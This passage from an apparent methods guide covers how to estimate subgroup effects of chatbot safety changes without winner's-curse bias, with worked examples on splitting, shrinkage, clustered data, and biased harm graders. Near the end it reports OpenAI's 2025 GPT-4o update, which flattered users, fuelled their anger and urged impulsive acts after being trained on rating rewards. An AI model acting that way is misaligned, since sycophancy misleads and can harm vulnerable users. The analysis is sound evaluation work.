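The evaluators may use any model and change it at every step, as long as they decide where to cut without looking at the outcomes of users still in the region. Those users then remain a random sample of everyone who fits the region's description, which is the same condition that makes honest estimation unbiased. The evaluators can't put removed users back, because those users' outcomes have already influenced the region's shape.

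Plain splitting is the special case of chiseling in which the evaluators never retrain the model after the initial sample. Suppose the initial sample is 20% of the 40,000 users and the search ends at a subgroup of 2,000. About 800 users on each policy in that subgroup still have unseen outcomes, so a single test can detect a harm of 4.2 points with 80% power, compared with 5.3 points after an even split. Plain splitting could also reserve 80% of users for the test, but it would have to choose the subgroup from the first 20% alone, while chiseling continues to learn from users outside the subgroup.

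Several tests share the 5% limit through a budget. If test t has a false positive rate of α_t, given that no earlier test was significant, the rates must satisfy

1 − (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − α_m) ≤ 0.05.

Two tests can each have an error rate of about 2.5%. A Bonferroni correction would give nearly the same rates, but it would ignore the results of earlier tests. If an earlier test on a larger region was not significant, the average there can't have been very high. The evaluators know the outcomes they have since removed, so they can calculate a ceiling on the average among the remaining users. Cheng and colleagues use this ceiling to lower the threshold for the next test. In randomised experiments their guarantee relies on large samples, but their simulated error rates were close to nominal even when the smallest tested region had only 30 people.

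The main measure of chiseling's gains was expected utility rather than power. The utility of a reported region is the amount by which its average effect exceeds the cutoff, multiplied by its share of the population. Utility is zero if the method reports nothing. In simulated trials with 100 characteristics, chiseling had 20% to 59% more expected utility than the next-best method when each used its best setting. The other methods included plain splitting and a version of splitting that tests ten nested regions after the split. When the prediction model had the wrong form, the gain was 13% to 40%.

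On real data from the survey experiment about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", the gain in utility was 32% to 141%. Finding a larger or worse-affected region also increases utility, so chiseling may not detect harm that much more often.

Chiseling doesn't provide a tight interval for the size of the effect. When Cheng and colleagues applied it to all 36,501 survey responses with a cutoff of 45 percentage points, it found a region containing about 4% of respondents, with an observed average effect of 50 points. The test supports the claim that the true average is above 45, but the observed 50 is probably too high, because the procedure reports a region only if its observed average is large enough to pass. An auditor who wants to claim at least 2 points of harm should therefore set the cutoff at 2 from the start. The region may also have a complicated shape, although evaluators can restrict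 it to simple ranges, such as users under 25 with accounts less than a year old.

### Intervals for a fixed list

If evaluators can list every candidate group before the test, they don't need to split the data. They can compute simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all of them contain their true effects in at least 95% of tests. For the 20 chatbot subgroups, a Bonferroni correction extends each interval to 3.02 standard errors on either side, or 4.1 points. The interval for any group the evaluators pick after seeing the results is valid because it is one of the 20.

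An honest interval for one subgroup after an even split is only slightly narrower, at plus or minus 3.7 points. Accepting the extra 0.4 points of width lets the evaluators choose the group using all the data and report on the other 19 as well. Longer lists widen the corrected interval only a little more. With the 136 candidates that two patient characteristics can produce in León and Anderson's search, it would grow to plus or minus 4.8 points for groups of the same size. The main restriction is that the evaluators can't add a group they think of later, and the correction covers only their own list, not the lists of other auditors.

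Simultaneous intervals do not correct the estimate in the middle, however, so the top subgroup's own figure remains exaggerated.

Chernozhukov and colleagues designed their method for open-ended searches, but they advise researchers to specify in advance any difference they consider important. A fixed list also lets evaluators who use a model to reduce noise choose whom to reserve for testing, rather than dividing the data at random. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, let the model learn from the reserved people's outcomes and characteristics and hide only which treatment they received. They reserve people whose outcomes give strong clues about their treatment, and let the model see the treatments of the others. In their simulations, this made the tests more powerful than a random division did. The tests check whether the treatment affected anyone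 in a group, so a significant result doesn't give the size of the average effect.

### Correcting the winner's estimate

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the top estimate itself. Suppose users who write in Portuguese rank first with an estimate of 3.5 points and the runner-up has 3.0. If the Portuguese estimate had been below 3.0, it would not have ranked first. Given this runner-up, the winning estimate follows a bell curve with everything below 3.0 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true effect μ for which 3.5 would be the median of the remaining curve:

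P(estimate ≥ 3.5 | estimate > 3.0, μ) = ½.

The solution is 1.4 points. Repeating the calculation with 2.5% and 97.5% in place of ½ gives the ends of a 95% interval, which Andrews and colleagues call conditional. The table shows these calculations for three possible results, assuming the subgroup estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 1.34 points.

| Top estimate | Runner-up | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
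|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.4 to 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.4 to 10.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 6.1 | 3.2 | −1.3 to 6.1 |
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 6.1 | 1.4 | −9.9 to 5.8 |

A clear winner needs no correction, and this method makes none, whereas a simultaneous interval would be wider than necessary. In a near-tie, the conditional interval becomes too wide to be of much use. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid interval that must also stay inside a very cautious simultaneous interval. If that simultaneous interval has 99.5% coverage for the 20 subgroups, it extends 4.9 points either way, so the hybrid interval in the last row can't go below minus 1.4. The hybrid has a weaker guarantee, because it is valid only on average over the groups that might have won, while the conditional interval is valid for each possible winner separately.

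The correction can change a real study's conclusion. Andrews and colleagues applied it to the best-performing treatment in an experiment on matching incentives for charitable gifts, and the corrected estimates fell below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval. The method uses all the data to choose the winner and to measure its effect, but it requires a finite list of candidates and a known rule for choosing among them. Evaluators have not followed such a rule if they look through a table and pick the group with the most striking story.

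### Pulling extreme estimates towards the average

Shrinkage corrects all the groups at once. It treats their true effects as draws from a common distribution, so an estimate far from the others is probably partly luck. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends this approach in a short blog post, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. A multilevel model estimates the effect in each group together with the spread of effects across groups. In its simplest form, the shrunken estimate for group k is

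w × (estimate for k) + (1 − w) × (average over all groups), with w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + SE_k²).

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true effects between groups and SE_k is the standard error of group k's estimate.

Suppose the 20 chatbot estimates average 0.3 points and have a variance of 2.8. Noise alone contributes a variance of 1.34² ≈ 1.8, which leaves about 1.0 for real differences. The weight is w = 1.0/(1.0 + 1.8) ≈ 0.36. If Portuguese-speaking users rank first with an estimate of 3.5 points, their shrunken estimate is

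0.36 × 3.5 + 0.64 × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 points.

If the model is right, the true effect lies between about minus 0.1 and 3.0 points with 95% probability. This interval is much narrower than any of the others because the model also uses data from the other 19 groups. But 20 groups give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between groups, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty. The estimated between-group variance of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.9, so the data are consistent with weights from about 0.05 to 0.5, and with shrunken estimates from about 0.5 to 1.9 points.

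The model can fail badly when one group is unlike the rest. Suppose the policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by 8 points in one subgroup and has no effect on the others. The between-group variance is then typically about 3.2 and the weight 0.64, so the shrunken estimate for the harmed subgroup is only about 5.3 points. Estimates for small groups shrink even more. An estimate of 10 points in a group of 141 users, with a standard error of 5 points, would shrink to 0.7 if the between-group variance were 1.0. Shrinkage prevents many false alarms from tiny groups, but it can hide severe harm in one of them.

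Andrews and colleagues found a related problem in data on economic mobility in the 50 largest American commuting zones. Standard shrinkage reduced the exaggeration in estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods but didn't remove it, because shrinkage fully corrects the winner's curse only when the true effects follow the assumed distribution.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, adapted shrinkage for product experiments at Meta so that it leaves very large effects almost unchanged. They estimate the usual spread of effects, τ, from past experiments. When they pull each estimate towards zero, they replace σ_b² with a variance specific to that estimate, (estimate² + τ)/4. If evaluators applied this to the chatbot subgroups with τ = 1, an estimate of 8 points would become 7.2 and one of 3.5 would become 2.3. This would preserve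 most of the estimated severe harm, but it would also leave more luck in the middling estimate than ordinary shrinkage does.

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian estimate needs further correction for selection. Mudd and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the results were selected. If a company tests many changes and reports those that pass a fixed threshold, no further correction is needed, because the Bayesian model already covers every change tested. If the company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful runs, a correction is needed. By the same logic, evaluators who shrink the estimates for all 20 subgroups of one test can pick the top one without further correction, but a provider that reruns a test until it looks safe can't rely on shrinkage to correct the selection.

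### A comparison on seven targets

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections with the uncorrected estimate in simulated experiments, scoring each method on seven measures. Six were bias, squared error and coverage, each calculated once for the true value of the chosen option and once for that of the best option. The seventh was regret, the loss from choosing an option that isn't the best. No method was best on all seven.

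In simulations that imitated tests with two to ten treatments on the platform Optimizely, cross-fitting was best at removing bias for the chosen option. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error, and the researchers' own new method had the best coverage. Choosing by the uncorrected estimate led to the least regret, because that choice used all the data.

Suppose the true effects in two chatbot subgroups differ by 2 points. Evaluators who compare the subgroups on the full data misidentify the worse one about 15% of the time, compared with about 23% on half the data. An evaluator who only has to decide which subgroup to investigate next should therefore rank them using all the data and leave the correction for the report.

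The new method, a form of empirical likelihood, tests possible values for the best option and keeps those consistent with the data. It uses a stricter threshold if the top two options are nearly tied. It also did well with yes-or-no outcomes, for which the intervals from sample splitting and from the hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

The main simulations had only two treatments and 20 to 100 people, so the advice based on them, to leave large differences uncorrected, has to be converted for chatbot tests. In the largest of these simulations, a "large" difference was four standard errors, which would be a gap of 7.6 points between two chatbot subgroups.

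### Choosing a method for the claim

The best method depends on what the evaluators want to say and on what they fixed before seeing the outcomes.

| Claim | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The policy harmed this group, which we named before the test, by about this much | Ordinary estimate on all the data | Nobody chose the group by its results |
| The policy harmed this group, which we picked from our list after the test | Simultaneous intervals, or the hybrid interval if it ranked first | The list was complete before the test |
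| The policy harmed this group, which we found by an open search, by about this much | One honest split | Enough users in the group in the estimation sample |
| In this group, which we found by an open search, the average harm exceeds 2 points | Chiseling | A cutoff set in advance |
| The policy affects some kinds of user more than others | Cross-fitting with a valid combined test, or repeated splitting | No need to name a group |
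| These are our best guesses for all 20 groups | Shrinkage | True effects that roughly fit the assumed distribution |

A single split is thus hardest to replace when auditors search freely and then want to state how much the policy harmed the group they found. With a list of 20 plausible groups, simultaneous intervals are usually better because they detect a real harm more often. However, evaluators have to choose the method before they see the outcomes. If they try all six methods and publish the most striking answer, they are again selecting a result for its size, and none of the methods corrects for that.

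## What must be kept apart when the data are conversations with a model?

The methods so far assume a table with one row per user, containing one outcome and characteristics that the provider recorded beforehand. In a chatbot's logs, however, one user has many conversations, the safety change alters what those conversations contain, and software usually labels which of them were harmful. Converting the logs into a table can carry errors from the partition sample into the estimation sample, or put the same error into both.

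### What an A/B test of a chatbot policy estimates

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define a chatbot's policy as a rule π that takes everything written so far in a conversation and returns the next message, or a probability for each possible next message. The system prompt, the fine-tuning and the sampling settings all belong to it. If Y(π) is a user's outcome when policy π governs the chatbot, the effect of replacing policy π′ with π is

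τ = E[ Y(π) − Y(π′) ].

Random assignment identifies this average, but the average covers very different conversations. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll answers with an insult and it escalates. The same policy leads to very different experiences because each user helps write the conversation.

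A provider can therefore estimate how much deploying the new policy changed the share of users with a harmful conversation, but the same test can't show that refusals caused the change. The policy may also have changed the chatbot's tone, answer length and follow-up questions, and the users who received refusals differ from those who didn't. To measure the effect of one message, Fresh and Shin compare different messages after the same conversational history, which requires the choice of message to be as good as random given that history. A provider could arrange this by randomising whether the chatbot refuses each time it would otherwise refuse.

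The definition also requires a stable policy. If the chatbot learns from some users during the test and uses what it learned with others, one user's outcome depends on other people's conversations, and the two halves of the data are no longer separate.

Fresh and Shin consider outcomes such as political attitudes, which a researcher measures once, after the conversation. In a safety test, the outcome usually comes from the conversations themselves, and the policy can change how many conversations users have. Suppose 1,000 users have 10,000 conversations under the old policy, 250 of them harmful, a rate of 2.5%. The new policy discourages harmless follow-up questions, so a similar group of 1,000 users has 8,000 conversations, again with 250 harmful ones. The rate per conversation rises to 3.1% even though the number of harmful conversations is the same. Counting harmful conversations per assigned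 user avoids this problem. However, a user who leaves after a refusal still counts as protected, even if they take harmful requests to another chatbot.

### Splitting by user, school or company

Honest estimation assumes that the people in one half of the data are independent of those in the other. Suppose each of the 40,000 users has ten conversations, and 2.5% of conversations are harmful under either policy. Suppose also that the outcomes of two conversations by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, because some people use the chatbot for riskier things than others. An analyst splits the conversations instead of the users, putting five of each user's conversations in each half.

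The outcome of a conversation is the user's own usual level plus a part peculiar to that conversation. With a correlation of ρ, the user's level accounts for a share ρ of the variance σ². Averaging m conversations shrinks only the peculiar part, so a user's average in one half has a variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). The user's level is the same in the other half. If a subgroup ranks first because chance put many risky users on the new policy, the same users raise its estimate again in the estimation sample. The share of the chance exaggeration that carries over is

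ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 68%.

With 20 subgroups and no true effect, the highest estimate in the partition sample is about 0.87 points too high on average. The supposedly honest estimate for the same subgroup is still 0.59 points too high on average, nearly a quarter of the base rate. A significant harm appears in about 20% of tests of that subgroup, compared with 2.5% under a proper split. If the analyst also treats all conversations as independent when calculating the standard error, that rate rises to about 47%.

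Putting each user entirely into one half prevents leakage between the halves, but the analyst must also compute the standard error with the user as the unit. In this example, the average of ten conversations by each user has 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the variance it would have if the conversations came from unrelated people. An analyst who splits by user but treats the conversations as independent when computing the standard error will still report a false harm in the top subgroup about 15% of the time.

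The same formula applies to larger clusters, such as whole schools or companies that a provider assigns to a policy. The members of a cluster share a teacher, an employer's instructions or a system prompt, and m is the number of the cluster's members in each half.

| Correlation within the unit | Conversations or people per unit in each half | Exaggeration carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 conversations | 21% |
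| 0.3 | 1 conversation | 30% |
| 0.3 | 5 conversations | 68% |
| 0.3 | 20 conversations | 90% |
| 0.01 | 250 pupils | 72% |

In the last row, pupils at the same school resemble each other so little that an analyst might ignore the resemblance, but splitting by pupil still carries over most of the exaggeration. Li, Harhay and colleagues (2026) used 0.01 as the lowest correlation in their simulations in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials*. They explain that when the grf software grows a causal forest, it draws whole clusters for each tree and treats a person's data as held out from a tree only if it used nobody from that person's cluster to grow that tree.

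If the provider instead assigns users individually within each company, a company's general level of risk affects the results under both policies about equally and mostly cancels out. But a company's users may still share a reaction to the change, such as when a law firm's staff all rely on the kind of answer that the new policy refuses, and that reaction can appear on both sides of the split. The shared reaction is part of the effect if the claim is about these particular companies, but for a claim about companies in general it reflects which companies happened to take part, so all of a company's users must stay on the same side of the split.

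Splitting by cluster can leave few clusters in each half. With 40 schools, each half has 20, with ten on each policy, and recruiting more pupils at the same schools hardly helps if the schools differ from one another.

Prompt-based safety tests also have clusters. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects of English. When they trained and tested filters on these prompts, they kept each original and its five versions on the same side of the split, because a filter could otherwise recognise a test request it had already seen in different words during training.

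### Groups that the change itself creates

Grouping users by whether they discussed self-harm during the test can mislead evaluators about how a safety change affects vulnerable users, because the change may affect who discusses self-harm. Suppose that under each policy 1,000 users raise the subject in their first messages. Of these, 200 are at high risk, and 30% of them have a harmful conversation of some kind during the test. The other 800 are merely curious, and 5% of them have a harmful conversation, usually on another subject. The new policy answers the first mention with a helpline number, after which half of the curious users drop the subject. That half has the same 5% rate as the rest. The evaluators define the group as users with at least two conversations about self-harm, which includes all 1,000 users under the old policy but only 600 under the new one. The share of the group with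 a harmful conversation rises from 10% to about 13%, even though the policy changes nobody's outcome.

| | Old policy: users | Old policy: harmful | New policy: users | New policy: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, continued | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Curious, continued | 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| **All who continued** | **1,000** | **100 (10%)** | **600** | **80 (13.3%)** |
| Curious, dropped the subject | 0 | 0 | 400 | 20 |
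| **Everyone who raised it** | **1,000** | **100 (10%)** | **1,000** | **100 (10%)** |

Among users who kept discussing self-harm, the new policy falsely appears to raise the rate of harmful conversations by a third. The false increase is about two standard errors from zero, and would be more than six in a test ten times as large. As with the earlier groups based on refusals, splitting the users doesn't remove the error, because the new policy leaves fewer curious users in the group in both halves. A fair comparison would be between the 600 users who continue under the new policy and the 600 similar users under the old one, but the old policy's data don't identify the second 600.

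The bias can also favour the provider. If a strict policy drives away the users who ask for the most dangerous things, the users still active in the fourth week will look safer than those still active under the old policy. The same problem affects groups based on conversation length, complaints, or whether a user tried to get round a refusal.

Evaluators therefore need characteristics fixed before the change, like the baseline data on patients and clinics that Li and colleagues use. A chatbot provider can use sign-up details and the subjects of users' conversations in the month before the test. It can also use the first message each user sends during the test, because the new policy has not yet answered. It can't use the opening message of the second conversation, because the policy's earlier answers may have influenced it. In the example, "raised self-harm in the first message" correctly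 gives 10% under both policies, and it also includes people who had never mentioned the subject before.

### Labels invented from the text

Evaluators often don't know beforehand which topics, types of user or kinds of harm to look for, so they use a clustering algorithm or a language model to generate categories from the conversations. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) calls the rule that turns a text into a category a codebook function, g. If researchers learn g from the same texts they use to estimate effects, the categories depend on who happened to get which treatment.

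They show this with four people, two of whom are randomly chosen to receive a treatment. The first two would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two would write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. If the first two are treated, the texts mention only morals and immigration, so a researcher who makes a category for each subject gets two categories. In four of the six possible assignments, all four subjects appear. An effect on writing about taxes therefore exists in some repetitions of the experiment and not in others, so it makes no sense to ask whether its estimate is right on average.

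Creating a label from the same conversations used to test it can also produce a winner's curse, in a form that is harder to notice. Suppose a language model reads complaints from users on the new policy and proposes the label "condescending medical advice". If such replies were more frequent in those conversations by chance, applying the label to the same conversations will show an effect due to chance. Egami and colleagues warn that this mistake is easy to make with text because people can justify almost any category after reading it.

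Their remedy is to develop the categories and the rule for assigning them using only the partition sample, which they call the training set. Researchers may cluster, read, rename and start again there as often as they like. They then fix the rule, the category names and some example documents, and apply the rule once to the estimation sample. They may check whether the categories still describe the texts in that sample, but they may not revise them. The prompt for a language model that grades harm is also part of the rule, so an evaluator who rewords it after seeing the estimation sample is using that sample to choose the rule.

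Egami and colleagues keep the test documents out of every preparatory step. That is stricter than necessary when types of user are learned only from messages written before the test. Policies were assigned at random afterwards, so those messages carry no information about which policy a user would get, and an algorithm that sees no outcomes can group all 40,000 users at once. This is unsafe if the evaluators try several groupings and keep the one with the most striking effects. Labels based on conversations during the test must come from the partition sample, and evaluators can use them to describe outcomes but not to define the groups.

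As usual, splitting the sample leaves fewer users for estimating effects. Here, researchers also can't calculate how many users the estimation sample needs for a kind of harm they haven't yet thought of. A different random split might also have suggested different labels, although Egami and colleagues regard this as no worse than two research teams choosing to measure different things.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, avoids splitting the sample by using labels created before the data were collected. By default, he labels texts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one recognisable concept. It records which of about 10,000 concepts are present in each text. Carlson uses all the data to test the treatment's effect on each concept, and only then has a language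 model describe the concepts that passed the test.

Running this many tests requires a strong correction. If the treatment affects 100 of the 10,000 concepts and every test uses the usual 5% threshold, Carlson calculates that there would be about 595 findings, 83% of them false, even if the tests catch all 100 real effects. He therefore limits the probability of making k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. The method suits experiments with a few hundred participants, which are too small to split in half.

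The theory treats the texts as independent, so a provider testing a chatbot would have to combine each user's conversations into one record. The labeller must also be independent of the data, which is doubtful if the provider trained it on the same logs. A concept's description can be wrong even when its test is right, and Carlson scores each description on texts held back for that purpose.

### Graders that misread one group

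A provider can't have people read 400,000 conversations, so it uses a grader, a classifier or language model that marks each one as harmful or not. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) already treated the mistakes of such software as measurement error. If a grader flags a share s of the harmful cases and a share f of the harmless ones, and the true rate of harm is p, the measured rate is

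s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

When s and f are the same under both policies, f cancels in the comparison and the measured effect is (s − f) times the true effect. So a grader that wrongly flags one dialect doesn't by itself create an effect where there is none. But if s − f differs between dialects, a true effect of the same size in each will appear to differ between them.

Kim and colleagues measured both error rates for several safety filters on prompts with the same content in different varieties of English. The table shows calculated results for one of these filters, an openly available text classifier, assuming a safety change reduced harm by 4 points in every group.

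| Variety of English | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Measured change (true change −4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | −2.2 |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | −2.2 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | −1.3 |

The filter flags harmless prompts in African American English twice as often as in Standard American English, which is seriously unfair to the people who write them. It also flags more of the harmful prompts, so the measured effect is the same for both dialects. For Chicano English speakers, the measured protection would be little more than half that for Standard American English speakers, although the true benefit was equal. This false difference would appear in both the partition and estimation samples because the same filter scored both, and adding users would only make the estimate of it more precise.

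Evaluators thus need both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the opposite direction in the same experiment, and its detection rate for harmful prompts was 3.1 points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language did worse than native speakers. They warn that a system that recognises little in a language will also flag little, so a report that gives only false positives can make the language the system handles worst look the most fairly treated.

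Grading errors can also create the appearance of an effect where none exists, if the safety change alters the text in a way that the grader misreads. Suppose the new policy makes the chatbot answer people in their own dialect, and the share of those users' harmless conversations that the grader flags as harmful rises from 5% to 10%. If the true rate of harm is 10% under both policies, the measured rate rises by 4.5 points. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, a 2026 study of hate-speech classifiers, one model misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. If a new policy makes the chatbot repeat a dangerous request while declining it, the measured harm could rise in the same way.

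Language models used as graders have similar weaknesses. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six of them judge whether the same answers were safe in English and in machine translation into five other languages. They measured each grader's consistency across languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For answers on violence and similar subjects, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 among the five graders for which it could be calculated. The grader with 0.09 gave the same verdict across languages almost 99% of the time, but only because it called nearly everything safe, so a high raw agreement rate does not show that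 a grader can recognize harm.

Government AI safety institutes compared two graders with human annotators who were native speakers, in a joint test of AI agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a grader and the annotators disagree about whether the agent passed. One grader was a model whose developer claims support only for English. The annotators could see the graders' verdicts, which may have made the graders look more accurate than they were. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), graders only had to tell whether a model had complied with a request or refused, and their agreement with people typically exceeded 85%, though it was lower and more variable in Igbo.

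Adding another grader, the usual remedy, helps less than it seems to because graders can share the same weakness. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on 1,800 cases, and the differences between languages stayed the same. That rules out a quirk of one model, but not a weakness shared by two models from the same company. The study's comparison with human labels, which also showed substantial agreement, is better evidence. Flipping labels at random to see whether the results survive, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did, doesn't help either. Its model rankings were stable, but the benchmark's documentation says this does not rule out systematic bias, the kind that produces false subgroup effects.

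Annotators who know the language or dialect can measure a grader's errors. The evaluators draw a random sample of users from each leaf and policy in the estimation sample, and the annotators label those users' conversations without knowing the policy or the grader's labels. For each leaf and policy, the evaluators average the human label minus the automatic one and add the result to the measured rate. The corrected rates are right on average by the annotators' standard, however bad the grader is and even if its errors differ between policies. An audit that samples only by language, or pools the two policies, can't provide this correction.

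The correction may be too noisy for a small leaf. With 200 labelled users on each policy, its standard error is about 2.2 points if the grader and the annotators disagree on 5% of users, and 4.5 points if they disagree on 20%. Using only the human labels would give a standard error of 3.0 points at a base rate of 10%, so correcting a grader that disagrees with the annotators on 20% of users would be less precise than using no grader.

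The human labels can be wrong for the same reason as the grader's. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Sap and others in which annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Annotators who don't know a dialect may misread it much as a grader does, and a grader trained on their labels will repeat their mistakes.

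## What have tests of real safety changes shown about who is helped or harmed?

Online platforms use many filters, warnings and other safety features, but there is little public evidence about whether they work or for whom. Most of it is in company blog posts and press interviews that give few experimental details, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026). Four cases have enough public detail to compare.

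| Case | Random assignment | Groups compared | When the testers chose them | Would splitting have changed the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor's filters | 200,000 members, with the filter or without | Three groupings by past behaviour | Unclear, but they used only behaviour from before the test | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | A small number of users | None published | – | No, because nobody measured the harm |
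| TikTok's safer feed | 10% of US users stayed on the old version | None published | – | Unknown without results |
| ChatGPT for Teens | None | Topics of conversation | Before the test, but the testers singled out the worst afterwards | Not for the largest change |

### Two filters on Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours, whose members join with their real names and home addresses. It tested filters for offensive content that comes close to breaking its rules. Grüning and Katsaros analysed results for 100,000 members in each of two trials. Half the members in each trial got the filter, and the other half saw everything.

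In Study 1, from 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would remove it. Many people had probably read the comment by then, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In Study 2, which began in November 2023, Google's Perspective software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as members wrote them, and the filter hid those that scored above a threshold. Views of offensive posts fell by 95% and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

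Neither filter measurably changed how often members visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. Members who saw less of the offensive content didn't write less of it either. The abstract reports no significant effect on any of Study 2's 13 other measures, but the results section reports one. The average toxicity of the comments members viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). This p-value is slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0038 for 13 tests, but the effect is plausible because hiding toxic comments should lower the average toxicity of those that remain.

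Grüning and Katsaros checked whether these averages combined gains for some members with losses for others. They grouped Study 1's members by their behaviour in the 30 days before the test: how many days they visited (up to 10, 11 to 20, or more), whether they wrote anything, and whether they saw any offensive comments. They found no significant difference in effect between groups on any of the 12 measures.

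Splitting the sample would not have changed this conclusion and would only have left fewer members for each comparison. The filter couldn't affect who belonged to which group, and the authors reported all the groups instead of picking the most extreme. They don't mention registering the groupings in advance, so they may have tried others. But analysts who try several groupings are usually tempted to keep the ones with striking results, and these results were not striking.

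### What Study 1's null result rules out

Study 1's null result is good evidence that the filter didn't drive members away. Members visited Nextdoor about 25 times each in the 30 days after joining the trial, and the published averages and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval for the filter's effect from about 0.4 fewer visits to 0.1 more. This rules out an average fall of more than about 1.5%, but not a smaller one.

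It is much weaker evidence about offensive comments because members write so few. The 50,000 people without the filter wrote about 600 in those 30 days, an average of 0.012 each. The 95% interval extends about 0.004 on either side of the estimated effect, which is a third of that average.

Comparisons between groups are even noisier. Study 1 had 22,664 frequent visitors and 56,514 infrequent ones. If behaviour varied equally in both groups, the difference between their effects would have a standard error about 2.5 times that of the overall effect. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power would then be about 0.9 visits. If the effects on offensive comments written differed by as much as the average rate of such comments, the test would miss that difference about two times in five. Frequent visitors' behaviour probably varies more, which would make differences harder to detect.

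Even the filter's direct effect on views apparently didn't differ significantly between the groups. That is odd, because daily visitors come across more offensive comments than weekly visitors, so a filter that hides 12% of those comments should hide more for daily visitors. Either the filter worked less well for daily visitors or the comparison missed a real difference.

Grüning and Katsaros also ran a Bayesian analysis, which they interpret as moderate to strong evidence of no effect. This analysis deserves little weight because it used random samples of only 1,000 members. In Study 2, it favoured "no effect" on views of offensive comments by about ten to one, even though the filter cut those views by 70% in the full data.

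The trials may also understate the filters' effects, because neighbours read and answer each other. If members with the filter stopped replying to offensive comments, discussions may have become calmer for members without it too, which would make the two groups look more alike.

Sample splitting would be more useful in Study 2, which tested seven overlapping groups separately. The toxicity of comments viewed fell significantly in four of the seven. In one, members who had visited at least ten times in the previous 30 days, the toxicity of posts viewed also fell. Seven groups and 13 measures make 91 tests, so chance alone would produce four or five significant results on average. The four results for comments agree with the main analysis, but the result for posts among frequent visitors could easily be luck.

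The seven groups total only 40,000 of Study 2's 100,000 members, so the authors could use the other 60,000 as an estimation sample to check the result for frequent visitors. Both trials' data are public, so other researchers could also use part of the data to search for untested combinations, such as frequent visitors who see many offensive comments but never write anything.

The trials measured behaviour on the site, so their data could not show who felt better or worse. A member who visited as often as before counts as unaffected, even if the filter spared them a good deal of distress.

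### A favourable test of the wrong outcome

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This was a general update, not a safety change, but its A/B tests failed in a way that any safety test could.

Those tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

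The ratings were an especially poor check on this update because OpenAI had also added them to the model's training as a reward. The company suspects this reward favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the model partly on the same kind of rating in the A/B test, so a fault that training had encouraged could look like an improvement.

OpenAI gives no results by group. Honest estimation would not have helped if the outcome was still user ratings, because splitting the data protects only the estimate for the outcome that the analysts recorded. Suppose they had grown a causal tree on half the users and found a leaf of people seeking advice about personal crises, whose share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 60% to 70%. They might have found the same 10-point gain in the other half, with an unbiased estimate and a valid confidence interval. They would then have listed these users as benefiting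 most, although the flattery might have harmed them most.

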